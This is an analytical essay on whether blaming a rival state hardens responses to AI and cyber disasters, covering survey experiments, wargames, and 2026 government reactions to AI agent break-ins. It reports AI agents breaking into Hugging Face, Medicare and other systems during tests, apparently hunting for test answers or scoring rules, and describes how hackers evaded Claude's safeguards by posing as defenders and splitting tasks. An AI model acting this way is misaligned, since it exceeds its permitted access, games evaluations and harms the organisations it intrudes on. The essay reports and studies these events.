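
Five cases cannot establish which of these features matters most, especially as several tend to occur together. The five are also famous, and people remember crises better than disputes that officials settled quietly, so the sample probably makes hardening look more common than it is. It leaves out, for example, the Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board that broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canada, a NATO member, knew the satellite was Soviet, cleaned up with American help and billed Moscow for about 6 million Canadian dollars. The Soviet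 Union paid 3 million in 1981, under a treaty on damage from space objects that both countries had already joined. The sample also leaves out an influenza strain, almost identical to one from about 1950, that had begun to spread in China and the Soviet Union a year before the crash. Many virologists now suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but no government made that accusation at the time.

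## What do experiments and crisis exercises show about blame?

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of blame, which historical cases cannot do because too much else differs between them, as it did between SARS and COVID-19. Researchers write several versions of a news story that differ in one detail, such as which country is blamed, and randomly assign each participant one version to read. If the groups' average answers differ, that detail is probably the reason.

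Most of the experiments relevant to blame concern cyberattacks. In a cyberattack, as in the grid blackout, people feel the damage before anyone knows who caused it, but a cyberattack is always deliberate.

### Anger without a named culprit

Two of the best-known studies varied the weapon and the damage but not the culprit. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published one in 2019, and a set of slides, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018), appears to describe the same experiment. Americans read one of nine accounts of an attack on a US power plant. The attackers used cyber, conventional or nuclear means and caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Kreps and Schneider found that people were reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack, even if it did as much harm as a conventional one. State A's voters may therefore be slower to demand air strikes over a blackout caused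 by software than over one caused by bombs. The experiment cannot show whether they would care that State B was to blame.

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) used more realistic material in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, an experiment with 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Participants watched professionally made television news reports of a terrorist attack on a railway, except for a control group that saw no report. In one report, a cyberattack derailed a train and killed seven passengers. In another, it stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Other groups saw the same outcomes from a conventional attack. Support for military retaliation was about as high after the deadly cyberattack as after the deadly conventional one. After the cyber theft, it was about 0.4 points lower on a six-point scale. Most of this difference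 came from the Israeli and British participants, while the Americans' answers hardly varied.

Nobody had yet identified the attacker in the cyber reports, but viewers of the deadly version still supported strikes on whoever it was. Shandler and colleagues attribute part of that support to anger, although anger accounts for only about a tenth of a point on the scale in their statistical model. They cite earlier work in which angry people wanted to punish groups that merely resembled the offender. An experiment about an unclaimed terrorist attack also offers some evidence that anger makes victims more certain than onlookers about who did it. If so, A's public could be convinced of B's guilt while people in countries that kept their power were still waiting for evidence.

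Unexpectedly, people in the control group, who had seen no report, supported retaliation as strongly as those who had watched reports of the deadly attacks. A follow-up with 737 people found that respondents who were given no details pictured an attack with many casualties, so a government may not calm people by saying very little after a disaster.

People can support some form of retaliation without wanting to escalate. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey in which 800 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, chose a response to a cyber crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose escalatory offensive action.

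### When the story names a country

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, came closer to testing blame. They asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios that varied which country was accused, how certain the intelligence was, how the United States would retaliate and how likely the conflict was to escalate. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70% sure that China had attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% sure that Britain had in the other.

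Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker's identity fell, according to *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), a Georgia Tech article about the research. The researchers put the threshold for public support at about 60% certainty, but it varied with the suspected country. At 50% certainty, respondents were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. The difference between allies and rivals mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

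This is good evidence that the same incomplete intelligence would count for more against State B than against one of A's allies. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, because respondents were choosing how to respond to an attack, with no option such as a joint investigation. The 60% figure is also an average over invented scenarios. A real president would rarely give the public a percentage, and could make weak evidence sound stronger.

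*Pick Your Poison*, an earlier working paper by Jardine and Porter, argues that doubt about the culprit makes attacks harder to deter but also limits escalation, because people are less willing to support severe retaliation. *Responding to Uncertainty*, by Hedgecock and Sukin, found that an attack's covertness, meaning how certain the attribution is and when it comes, affected support for retaliation more than the weapon or the damage did. Support for retaliation could therefore depend on when A's investigators name State B, as well as on the strength of their case.

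The type of attacker affects how people label a cyberattack, even when no country is named. Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023), in *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, asked 3,036 people in the United States, Britain and Israel whether they would call an incident cyberterrorism. Each person judged seven scenarios assembled at random from lists of attackers, methods, motives, outcomes and targets. People were 8.7 percentage points less likely to use the label when the attacker was unknown than when it was "a foreign country". The gap was 7.3 points for a lone hacker and 4.1 points for an unaffiliated group of hackers. It mostly disappeared for hackers with ties to a foreign government, even if they were nominally independent. In the grid case, being a private business might make little difference to how people judge a contractor with a link to B's intelligence service.

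These effects are moderate. Who carried out the attack mattered about as much as what it did, since people were 9.0 points more likely to call an attack terrorism if it released stolen personal data than if it did no damage. But Shandler and colleagues measured only what people called the attack, and someone can call an attack terrorism without wanting military retaliation.

An attack by a fellow citizen can provoke demands for a harsher response than one by a foreigner. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) quotes a survey study in which Americans generally preferred to answer cyberattacks with cyberattacks. Pressure for a harsher response grew with the severity of the attack, "especially if the aggressor is a US citizen". Respondents may have seen an attack by a fellow citizen as a betrayal. A blackout that began in A's own industry could therefore make people as angry as one from B.

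People must also believe the accusation. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* uses two experiments to test whether endorsements from politicians, intelligence agencies and independent experts change Americans' confidence in claims about who carried out a cyberattack. Its survey data show that Americans are polarised, particularly over the threat from Russia. Kreps and Das reported in 2017 that uncertainty about an attribution reduces support, but that endorsement by both parties can restore some of it. A's opposition leaders could therefore strengthen or weaken the case against B by what they say about the agent's logs.

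### Accidents and machines

In an AI disaster, the harm may be an accident, and a machine may have chosen the steps that led to it. None of these cyber experiments included either possibility. The closest was a version of the cyberterrorism scenarios in which the motive was unknown. People were 3.1 points less likely to use the label in that version than when the motive was revenge. But an unknown motive may still be malicious, so this result is a weak guide to how people would respond to a proven accident.

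People can easily mistake an accident for an attack at first. Ryan Shandler gave Georgia Tech the example of a water plant in Florida, where a reported major cyberattack turned out to be an employee's mistake.

Most of the available evidence on machines concerns cases in which the machine is the victim rather than the attacker. In one set of wargames, national security professionals responded after an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and they escalated less when it was a drone. Players who lost a drone had no dead pilot to avenge, so their restraint is weak evidence of how they would respond if an AI agent killed hospital patients.

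President Trump's accusations over COVID-19 reached the whole country at once, during a deadly epidemic and an election campaign, so comparing American opinion before and after them cannot isolate the effect of blaming a rival state for harm that nobody intended. To do that, a researcher would have to give everyone the same facts about the disease and show the accusation only to a randomly chosen group.

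### What officials asked first

In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, began running a fictional AI crisis with officials and analysts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of the scenario, "Robot Insurgency". It is part of the "Day After AGI" series. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Participants played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security.

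In the first turn, an attack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The briefing did not identify a culprit. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

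In every run, participants discussed who was behind the attack, and whether China was involved was a central concern. They also asked whether more attacks were coming, and said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive action. Their preferred response depended on the suspect:

| Suspect | Preferred response | Role for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
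| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks before the agent spreads | Partner, needed at once |

Participants thought these plans were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help with infected networks. But they identified some steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted faster ways to trace an agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an attack. In all four runs, they said cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue agent, and that a back channel for it should exist before the crisis.

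Experienced participants said that attribution would decide whether the rival is an enemy or a partner. But Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find gaps in American preparations, not to measure the effect of blame. The facilitators invited participants to discuss attribution in the first turn, which partly explains its prominence. No group received a briefing that China was responsible, so participants described a warlike response but never had to choose one on firm evidence. Every group heard about the rogue agents only after it had considered war, and nobody played the Chinese government. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, but 11 of those took part in the same run, and junior analysts made up most of another.

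The list of suspects also leaves out an agent that escapes by accident from a Chinese laboratory. Such an agent would be both rogue and Chinese, so it would fit two of the incompatible plans. Participants saw that intent mattered, since they asked for a way to establish it, but the exercise did not require them to decide what they would do if China had lost control of its own system.

### Forty-two people and a hypothetical strike

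A much smaller experiment seems to favour cooperation. Forty-two people recruited from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, estimated how likely four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China were in the next 100 years. About half first imagined being the American president. In their scenario, a Chinese AI system had begun improving itself rapidly, and China would soon give it control of systems including the Chinese military. Their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike, and participants had to decide whether to authorise it.

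| Event in the next 100 years | Average estimate without the scenario | Average estimate after the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual and robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research in a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

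The combined p-value was 0.040, meaning that if the scenario had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time. All four estimates rose, which is suggestive. But 38% of those who read the scenario, about eight people, also authorised the strike.

The sample is far too small and unusual to represent the American public or its officials. Readers of a forum about AI risk have often thought about such treaties already, and a few different recruits could have changed the averages noticeably. A bigger problem is that participants predicted cooperation without saying whether they wanted it. Someone who preferred that the United States stay ahead could still raise their estimate for inspections because a frightening crisis now seemed more likely to force both countries to accept them. The scenario also contains no disaster and no accusation of causing one. It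 combines a powerful AI, a secretive rival and advice to start a war, and the control group read nothing in its place, so the experiment cannot show which of these changed the answers. The author called the experiment a small pilot and recommended more robust ones with other groups.

### What leaders know that respondents don't

Survey experiments can show how the public first reacts to new information. Those reactions matter to leaders who need votes, and can restrain them as well as push them to act. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, reported on research suggesting that Americans might press their leaders to keep a cyber conflict from escalating.

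But survey respondents answer in minutes, usually alone, and face no consequences for being wrong. State A's president would see intelligence that the public could not, as Eisenhower did after Sputnik. Allies might ask for proof before they joined any sanctions. The president might have weeks to decide, and in that time B could release the logs, threaten retaliation or offer help. The president would also have reasons to accuse B that survey respondents don't, such as deflecting blame for a failure to protect the grid.

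Results can depend on the research method. In one study that compared an online wargame with survey experiments, the surveys suggested that having nuclear weapons tailored to limited uses makes escalation more likely, but this trend was weaker in the game. Results can also depend on who the enemy is. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national survey experiment, raises the concern that earlier studies relied almost entirely on Americans and often used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval of autonomous weapons.

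Exercises come closer than experiments do to the way governments deliberate. They are good for discovering what advisers would ask, which facts they would lack and which plans nobody has written. Organisers often use them for that purpose. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, for example, came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025. But players know that nobody will die if they choose badly, and a few runs cannot establish how often a real committee would choose war or cooperation.

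### An experiment on the blackout

None of these studies randomly varied whether an AI disaster came from a rival, as a direct test would have to. In such a test, American respondents could all read about the same blackout, caused by an AI agent and with the same number of deaths. Researchers would randomly vary where the agent came from (an American company, a British one, a Chinese one or an unknown source) and why it caused the blackout (it escaped during a test, somebody ordered it to, or investigators cannot tell), which gives 12 versions.

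Comparing the Chinese accident with the British accident would show the effect of rivalry when nobody meant harm. Comparing the Chinese accident with the Chinese attack would show how much intent matters when people know the rival is the source. The American accident would show whether people turn to regulation when they have no foreigner to blame. The researchers could also vary whether a person or the agent chose to cut off the hospitals.

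Experiments would need to ask about joint and national measures separately, because people may want both. Respondents could rate an incident channel, mutual inspections, export bans and a faster military AI programme. They should also have to choose between joint and national measures at least once, such as by deciding whether to share the AI agent's logs with Chinese investigators or classify them.

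The sample would have to be large. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is about evenly divided, detecting a ten-point gap between two versions takes about 400 people per version by the usual statistical standards, and a five-point gap takes about 1,600. With 21 people per group, roughly as in the LessWrong pilot, only a gap of more than 40 points would show up reliably. Testing whether an accident excuses a rival less than it excuses an ally would take about twice as many people per version as detecting a simple gap of the same size. Having each respondent judge several scenarios, as in the cyberterrorism study, could reduce the number needed.

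Three weeks later, the researchers should return to people who had read that the cause was unknown and tell some of them that the agent had escaped by accident. If support for sanctions stayed high in that group, an early suspicion would have persisted despite the new evidence. They should also run the study in China with an American agent, because an agreement would need support there as well.

Officials would need an exercise of their own, with whole teams assigned at random to different briefings and another team playing the rival. The number of teams would matter more than the number of players, because people in the same room influence one another. This would be expensive, but *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players, enough for nearly 50 teams of a dozen. Smith and colleagues are considering future runs of Robot Insurgency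 in which participants can quickly trace the attack. They could tell half the teams that the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and the other half that the laboratory was American, then see whether participants still asked for the back channel.

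## How did governments respond when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

Nobody has yet run an experiment like the one proposed for the blackout, but there were real accidents to study in 2026, when several AI agents that American companies were training or testing got into other organisations' computers. These are the closest cases so far to a laboratory accident.

### What the agents did

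Hugging Face is an American company whose platform developers use to store and share AI models. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to tests of hacking ability.

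Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was involved, but OpenAI identified the models. On 26 August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation, which found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for the solutions to their own test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. The investigators differed slightly about intent despite extensive records and a cooperative developer, but neither concluded that a person had ordered the attack.

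The other main case began earlier, on 19 June, but came to light later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, nearly 12 weeks after the breach. The warning went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day, and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

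Australians learned of the Medicare breach on 24 September from outlets such as iTnews (*Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*). The data were aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI's agents had entered at least four Australian government sites, including Medicare's, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Another agent got into a research database at the New South Wales crime statistics office.

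On 30 July Anthropic, a rival American developer, disclosed similar accidents in which its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri later said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

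### Why a mild response was likely

These cases caused no known deaths, and the known losses were small. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications of the Medicare breach "minor". In the railway experiment by Shandler and colleagues, people supported military retaliation less after a cyber theft than after a deadly cyberattack. A country's calm response to the copying of statistics is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if a breach caused deaths in its hospitals.

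OpenAI also confessed. It found the Medicare breach in its own records and offered Services Australia supporting evidence, so the agency's staff did not have to work out whether a foreign intelligence service had been copying their files. The confession was slow, though, and California's attorney general alleges that it was incomplete. He says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told his investigators of more than 80. (Those were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim.)

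The main victims were an American company and the government of an American ally. No government that regards the United States as a rival has said that one of these agents entered its systems. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said in November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

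All of this made accusations between governments less likely. If governments had accused one another anyway, that would have been strong evidence that even small accidents lead to rivalry. Their restraint is much weaker evidence that they would stay calm after something like the grid blackout.

### The United States

The federal government said little at first. On 23 July the FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in in September. At the end of that month, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. That investigation may not have been a response to the break-ins,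 because Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident.

President Trump responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

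In June, before the break-ins, the administration blocked an Anthropic model over a suspected flaw in its safeguards, according to *The AI Attack Was American But the Defense Was Chinese* (Cody, 2026), an opinion article that is very critical of American policy. The article says the administration also pressed OpenAI to hold back a model. If this is right, Washington had other tools when it chose to rely on a voluntary accord in September.

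Trump refused to slow AI development. In November he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called "almost completely good", though he also said "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In these remarks he did not blame an enemy for the accidents or describe a common danger that would require restraint. The choice of Clayton, the intelligence chief, to lead the new force is the clearest sign of a national-security framing, because intelligence chiefs usually watch foreign adversaries. But Trump may have wanted him for other reasons, and a new body's first leader is weak evidence of what it will do.

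A few politicians wanted exceptional measures. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote in late November that Congress must pause advanced AI development urgently and ban artificial superintelligence. The Copenhagen School would call this a securitizing move, but Congress had not accepted it.

The most forceful American response came from California, which treated the Hugging Face break-in as a matter for ordinary law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. He accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a claim that Californian cities and counties have also used against lead paint makers. The state wants a court order against unsafe testing, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues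 OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigators, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. This account fits poorly with either speech that State A's president could give. If a careless company caused the accident, the obvious remedy is to punish and supervise it. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over an industry-wide problem, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

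### Australia

Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and ordered a rapid review. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Richard Marles, the defence minister and deputy prime minister, had met Altman in September, about a week before the company told the government about the breach. That meeting may have made the delay more embarrassing for both sides.

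At the October hearing in Sydney, Kwon admitted that OpenAI's initial response had fallen short. He said the company now monitored its tests in real time, which had allowed it to warn New South Wales about the other intrusion within 48 hours. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar case on Australian sites. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

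On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a planned regulator that could fine companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. Ministers would also consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by its models. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

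Most of this was still a promise in December. Albanese announced mandatory reporting, but the recommendation was only that the government "consider" it, as Bot Mutiny noted in *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to bring its AI legislation to parliament in 2027. OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment for the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

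The government had been working on AI standards before the breach. In September a junior minister, Andrew Charlton, said it hoped to introduce bills by the end of the year. The breach fits Kingdon's account of a policy window fairly well, since it gave ministers a reason to strengthen a proposal their officials were already preparing. It also showed them a specific gap to fill, because both companies admitted that they could choose whether to report such a breach.

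Security agencies took part in the response but did not take it over. The prime minister's department ran the review with several bodies, including the Australian AI Safety Institute and the Australian Signals Directorate, which collects electronic intelligence and defends government networks. Albanese suggested national security was the reason for withholding the full report. The secrecy probably had more to do with weaknesses in government websites than with an adversary, since the measures apply to companies and the government expects to protect those that report promptly from some penalties. It is therefore probably weaker evidence of a national-security framing than such secrecy would normally be.

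### Did the alliance keep Australia from blaming Washington?

Australia, a treaty ally of the United States since 1951, pursued OpenAI and did not publicly accuse the American government. It might have been less trusting if the agent had come from a Chinese company.

Australia's past conduct gives some reason to think it would respond more strongly if China were blamed. In 2018, it effectively barred the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from supplying its 5G networks. It acted out of concern that a foreign government might direct such a supplier, and didn't need to show that either company had broken into anything. In 2020, Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 also drew it into a dispute with the Chinese state. The survey by Jardine, Porter and Shandler supports the same conclusion, although its respondents were American. They were more willing to retaliate against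 China than against Britain on equally uncertain evidence.

Australian officials also readily accuse states they believe are responsible. In October 2026, a month after the Medicare disclosure, the Signals Directorate called AI an "unprecedented" threat and said that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies (The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026)). But those were deliberate operations by people working for governments, so the contrast with OpenAI's agent reflects a difference in conduct as well as nationality.

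California is a better comparison because Bonta had no alliance to protect. He also pursued the company rather than the federal government, and he went further than Australia by suing it. In both cases the developer admitted running the agent, and neither government had evidence that an American official had asked for the break-in. Those facts are enough to explain why Australia pursued the company, even without the alliance.

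The Australian government did not simply defer to American interests, either. It had already refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law when they train models on Australian work. On 24 November, the foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the Senate that the United States and China were competing "with less regard for the guardrails" that had once contained their rivalry, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*. Her criticism of both countries suggests that Australia did not expect to stay silent about American conduct.

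The alliance may have mattered in a less visible way, by making ministers more willing to believe OpenAI. If a Chinese developer had given the same account of a research agent that went too far, Australian intelligence officers would probably have asked whether it was a cover for espionage. Only a similar admission from a Chinese company could show how much that suspicion would change the government's response.

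### China

According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow development as an attempt to hold China back. In making these criticisms, it did not accuse Washington of ordering the break-ins or deny that they had happened.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could feel them. But Thorbecke also cites an American security firm's test in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment. She thinks a more serious Chinese accident will probably happen eventually.

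In September, the Chinese government released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether AI could exceed human control. Thorbecke notes that an English version also appeared, clearly for Western readers. The timing is poor evidence that the break-ins prompted the framework, since Chinese authorities had published the first two editions in September 2024 and September 2025, though the break-ins may have influenced its wording.

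On 19 November, Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, 2026, a Chinese state newspaper). This wording treats AI as a problem for all of humanity and the United States as a partner. It also committed Xi to little, since his government already wants control over most technology and he did not offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories.

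The Hugging Face incident gave Chinese leaders promising material they could use against the United States. American AI models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so the company used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai that anyone can download. Cody's article presents this as a national contest in which America supplied the attacker and China the defender. Another writer could use the same facts to argue for cooperation, since a Chinese product helped an American company recover from an American accident.

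### A company's problem

Sorting the responses by words, institutions and measures gives a mixed picture:

| Government | Words | Institutions in charge | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (federal) | AI is "almost completely good", but needs care | The companies and their auditors, and a force under the intelligence chief | Voluntary accord, inquiries |
| California | A careless company | Attorney general and a state court | Lawsuit |
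| Australia | "Completely unacceptable" | Prime minister's department, and later a regulator | Plans for compulsory reporting, outside tests and penalties |
| China | "Human control", but also "fearmongering" | Safety policymakers, with Xi speaking abroad | Safety framework, talks with Washington |

None of these governments blamed another state for the accidents, and none adopted the kind of emergency measure that securitization is supposed to make acceptable. California and Australia mostly treated the accidents as a company's problem, to be solved with courts, regulators and reporting rules. The US federal government also worked mainly through the companies but left them more freedom. China's statements came closest to presenting the accidents as a problem for all humanity, but China had the least to lose from saying so because no Chinese company was under investigation.

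The break-ins therefore did little to nationalize the response, but they didn't make most governments treat AI as humanity's problem either. Australia's rules may still affect other countries, because a developer that has to report to the Australian government may find it simpler to use the same procedure everywhere. American utilities' inspections after Three Mile Island similarly became a model for other countries. But a reporting duty under Australian law wouldn't require any government to warn another.

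### Did the break-ins lead to the US–China agreement?

The main evidence for a humanity-level response is an agreement between the United States and China. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI".

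The agreement came about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, but the timing alone doesn't show that the intrusion led to it. The two governments had already been discussing AI for years. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on the subject, and their diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi had also met in Beijing earlier in 2026.

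The September announcements refer to "the next exchange", to take place by November. Officials may have already held at least one exchange under Trump, or the drafters may have counted the summit as the first. The wording does not make clear which, or whether anyone had proposed an incident channel before July. The break-ins cannot have started the conversation between Washington and Beijing about AI, but they may have changed what the two governments wanted from it.

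The best evidence that the break-ins influenced governments is that the new channel is specifically for AI incidents. The Geneva meeting had ended without a joint statement, and the 2024 nuclear commitment concerned one specific military use. The new channel is much closer to the problem that the Hugging Face case had revealed. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's accidents had brought out-of-control agents to the forefront as a shared concern. The Medicare breach probably came too late to matter, since it became public only a day before the White House's announcement.

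The two sides could well have agreed to the AI channel without the break-ins, because relations were improving generally and AI was one item among many. At the same summit, they extended a trade truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Officials who were already working on ways to prevent military crises could easily have included AI in that work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested another reason, that Trump felt free to approve AI talks because he was confident of America's lead.

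Neither government mentioned OpenAI or Hugging Face in the passages announcing the channel. This is only slight evidence against a connection, because governments often leave out such details, especially when naming an incident would embarrass one side. Records of what each side proposed in the spring would be far better evidence. If a draft from May already contained an incident channel, the break-ins at most helped to get it approved, but if the idea first appeared in August, they probably mattered a good deal.

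On present evidence, the break-ins probably made an existing discussion more urgent and more specific. Chernobyl had a similar effect on nuclear accident notification, for which East and West had already agreed on guidelines. But in 1986 governments produced a treaty with defined duties within five months, while the September announcements created a channel without defining what counts as an incident.

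### Talks and restrictions in the same week

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterward, he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That commitment is broader than the nuclear one of 2024, but VOA reported that it appeared in no written statement. Because unwritten understandings are easy to reach and hard to enforce, this one is weaker evidence of cooperation than the September agreement.

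The United States and China kept competing throughout. On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. The rules suggest that a common danger had not displaced this competition, because Washington was still trying to keep Chinese developers behind even though it wanted to exchange testing methods with China. They are not evidence that the break-ins hardened American policy, since Washington had been limiting China's access to chips for years. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules, but Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety that week.

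## How do governments respond to AI events they blame on a rival?

The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 belonged to American companies, so those cases cannot show how Washington would treat harm that came from China. Some other events are closer to that case. Chinese hackers allegedly used an American model for espionage, a Chinese company released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models. Washington restricted Chinese access to American technology several times in this period, so a restriction that followed one of these events may not have been a response to it.

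### Espionage with an American model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Two months later it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used the agent for spying. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude it was running defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

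Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from searching a network to attacking it. They also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information labeled as secret.

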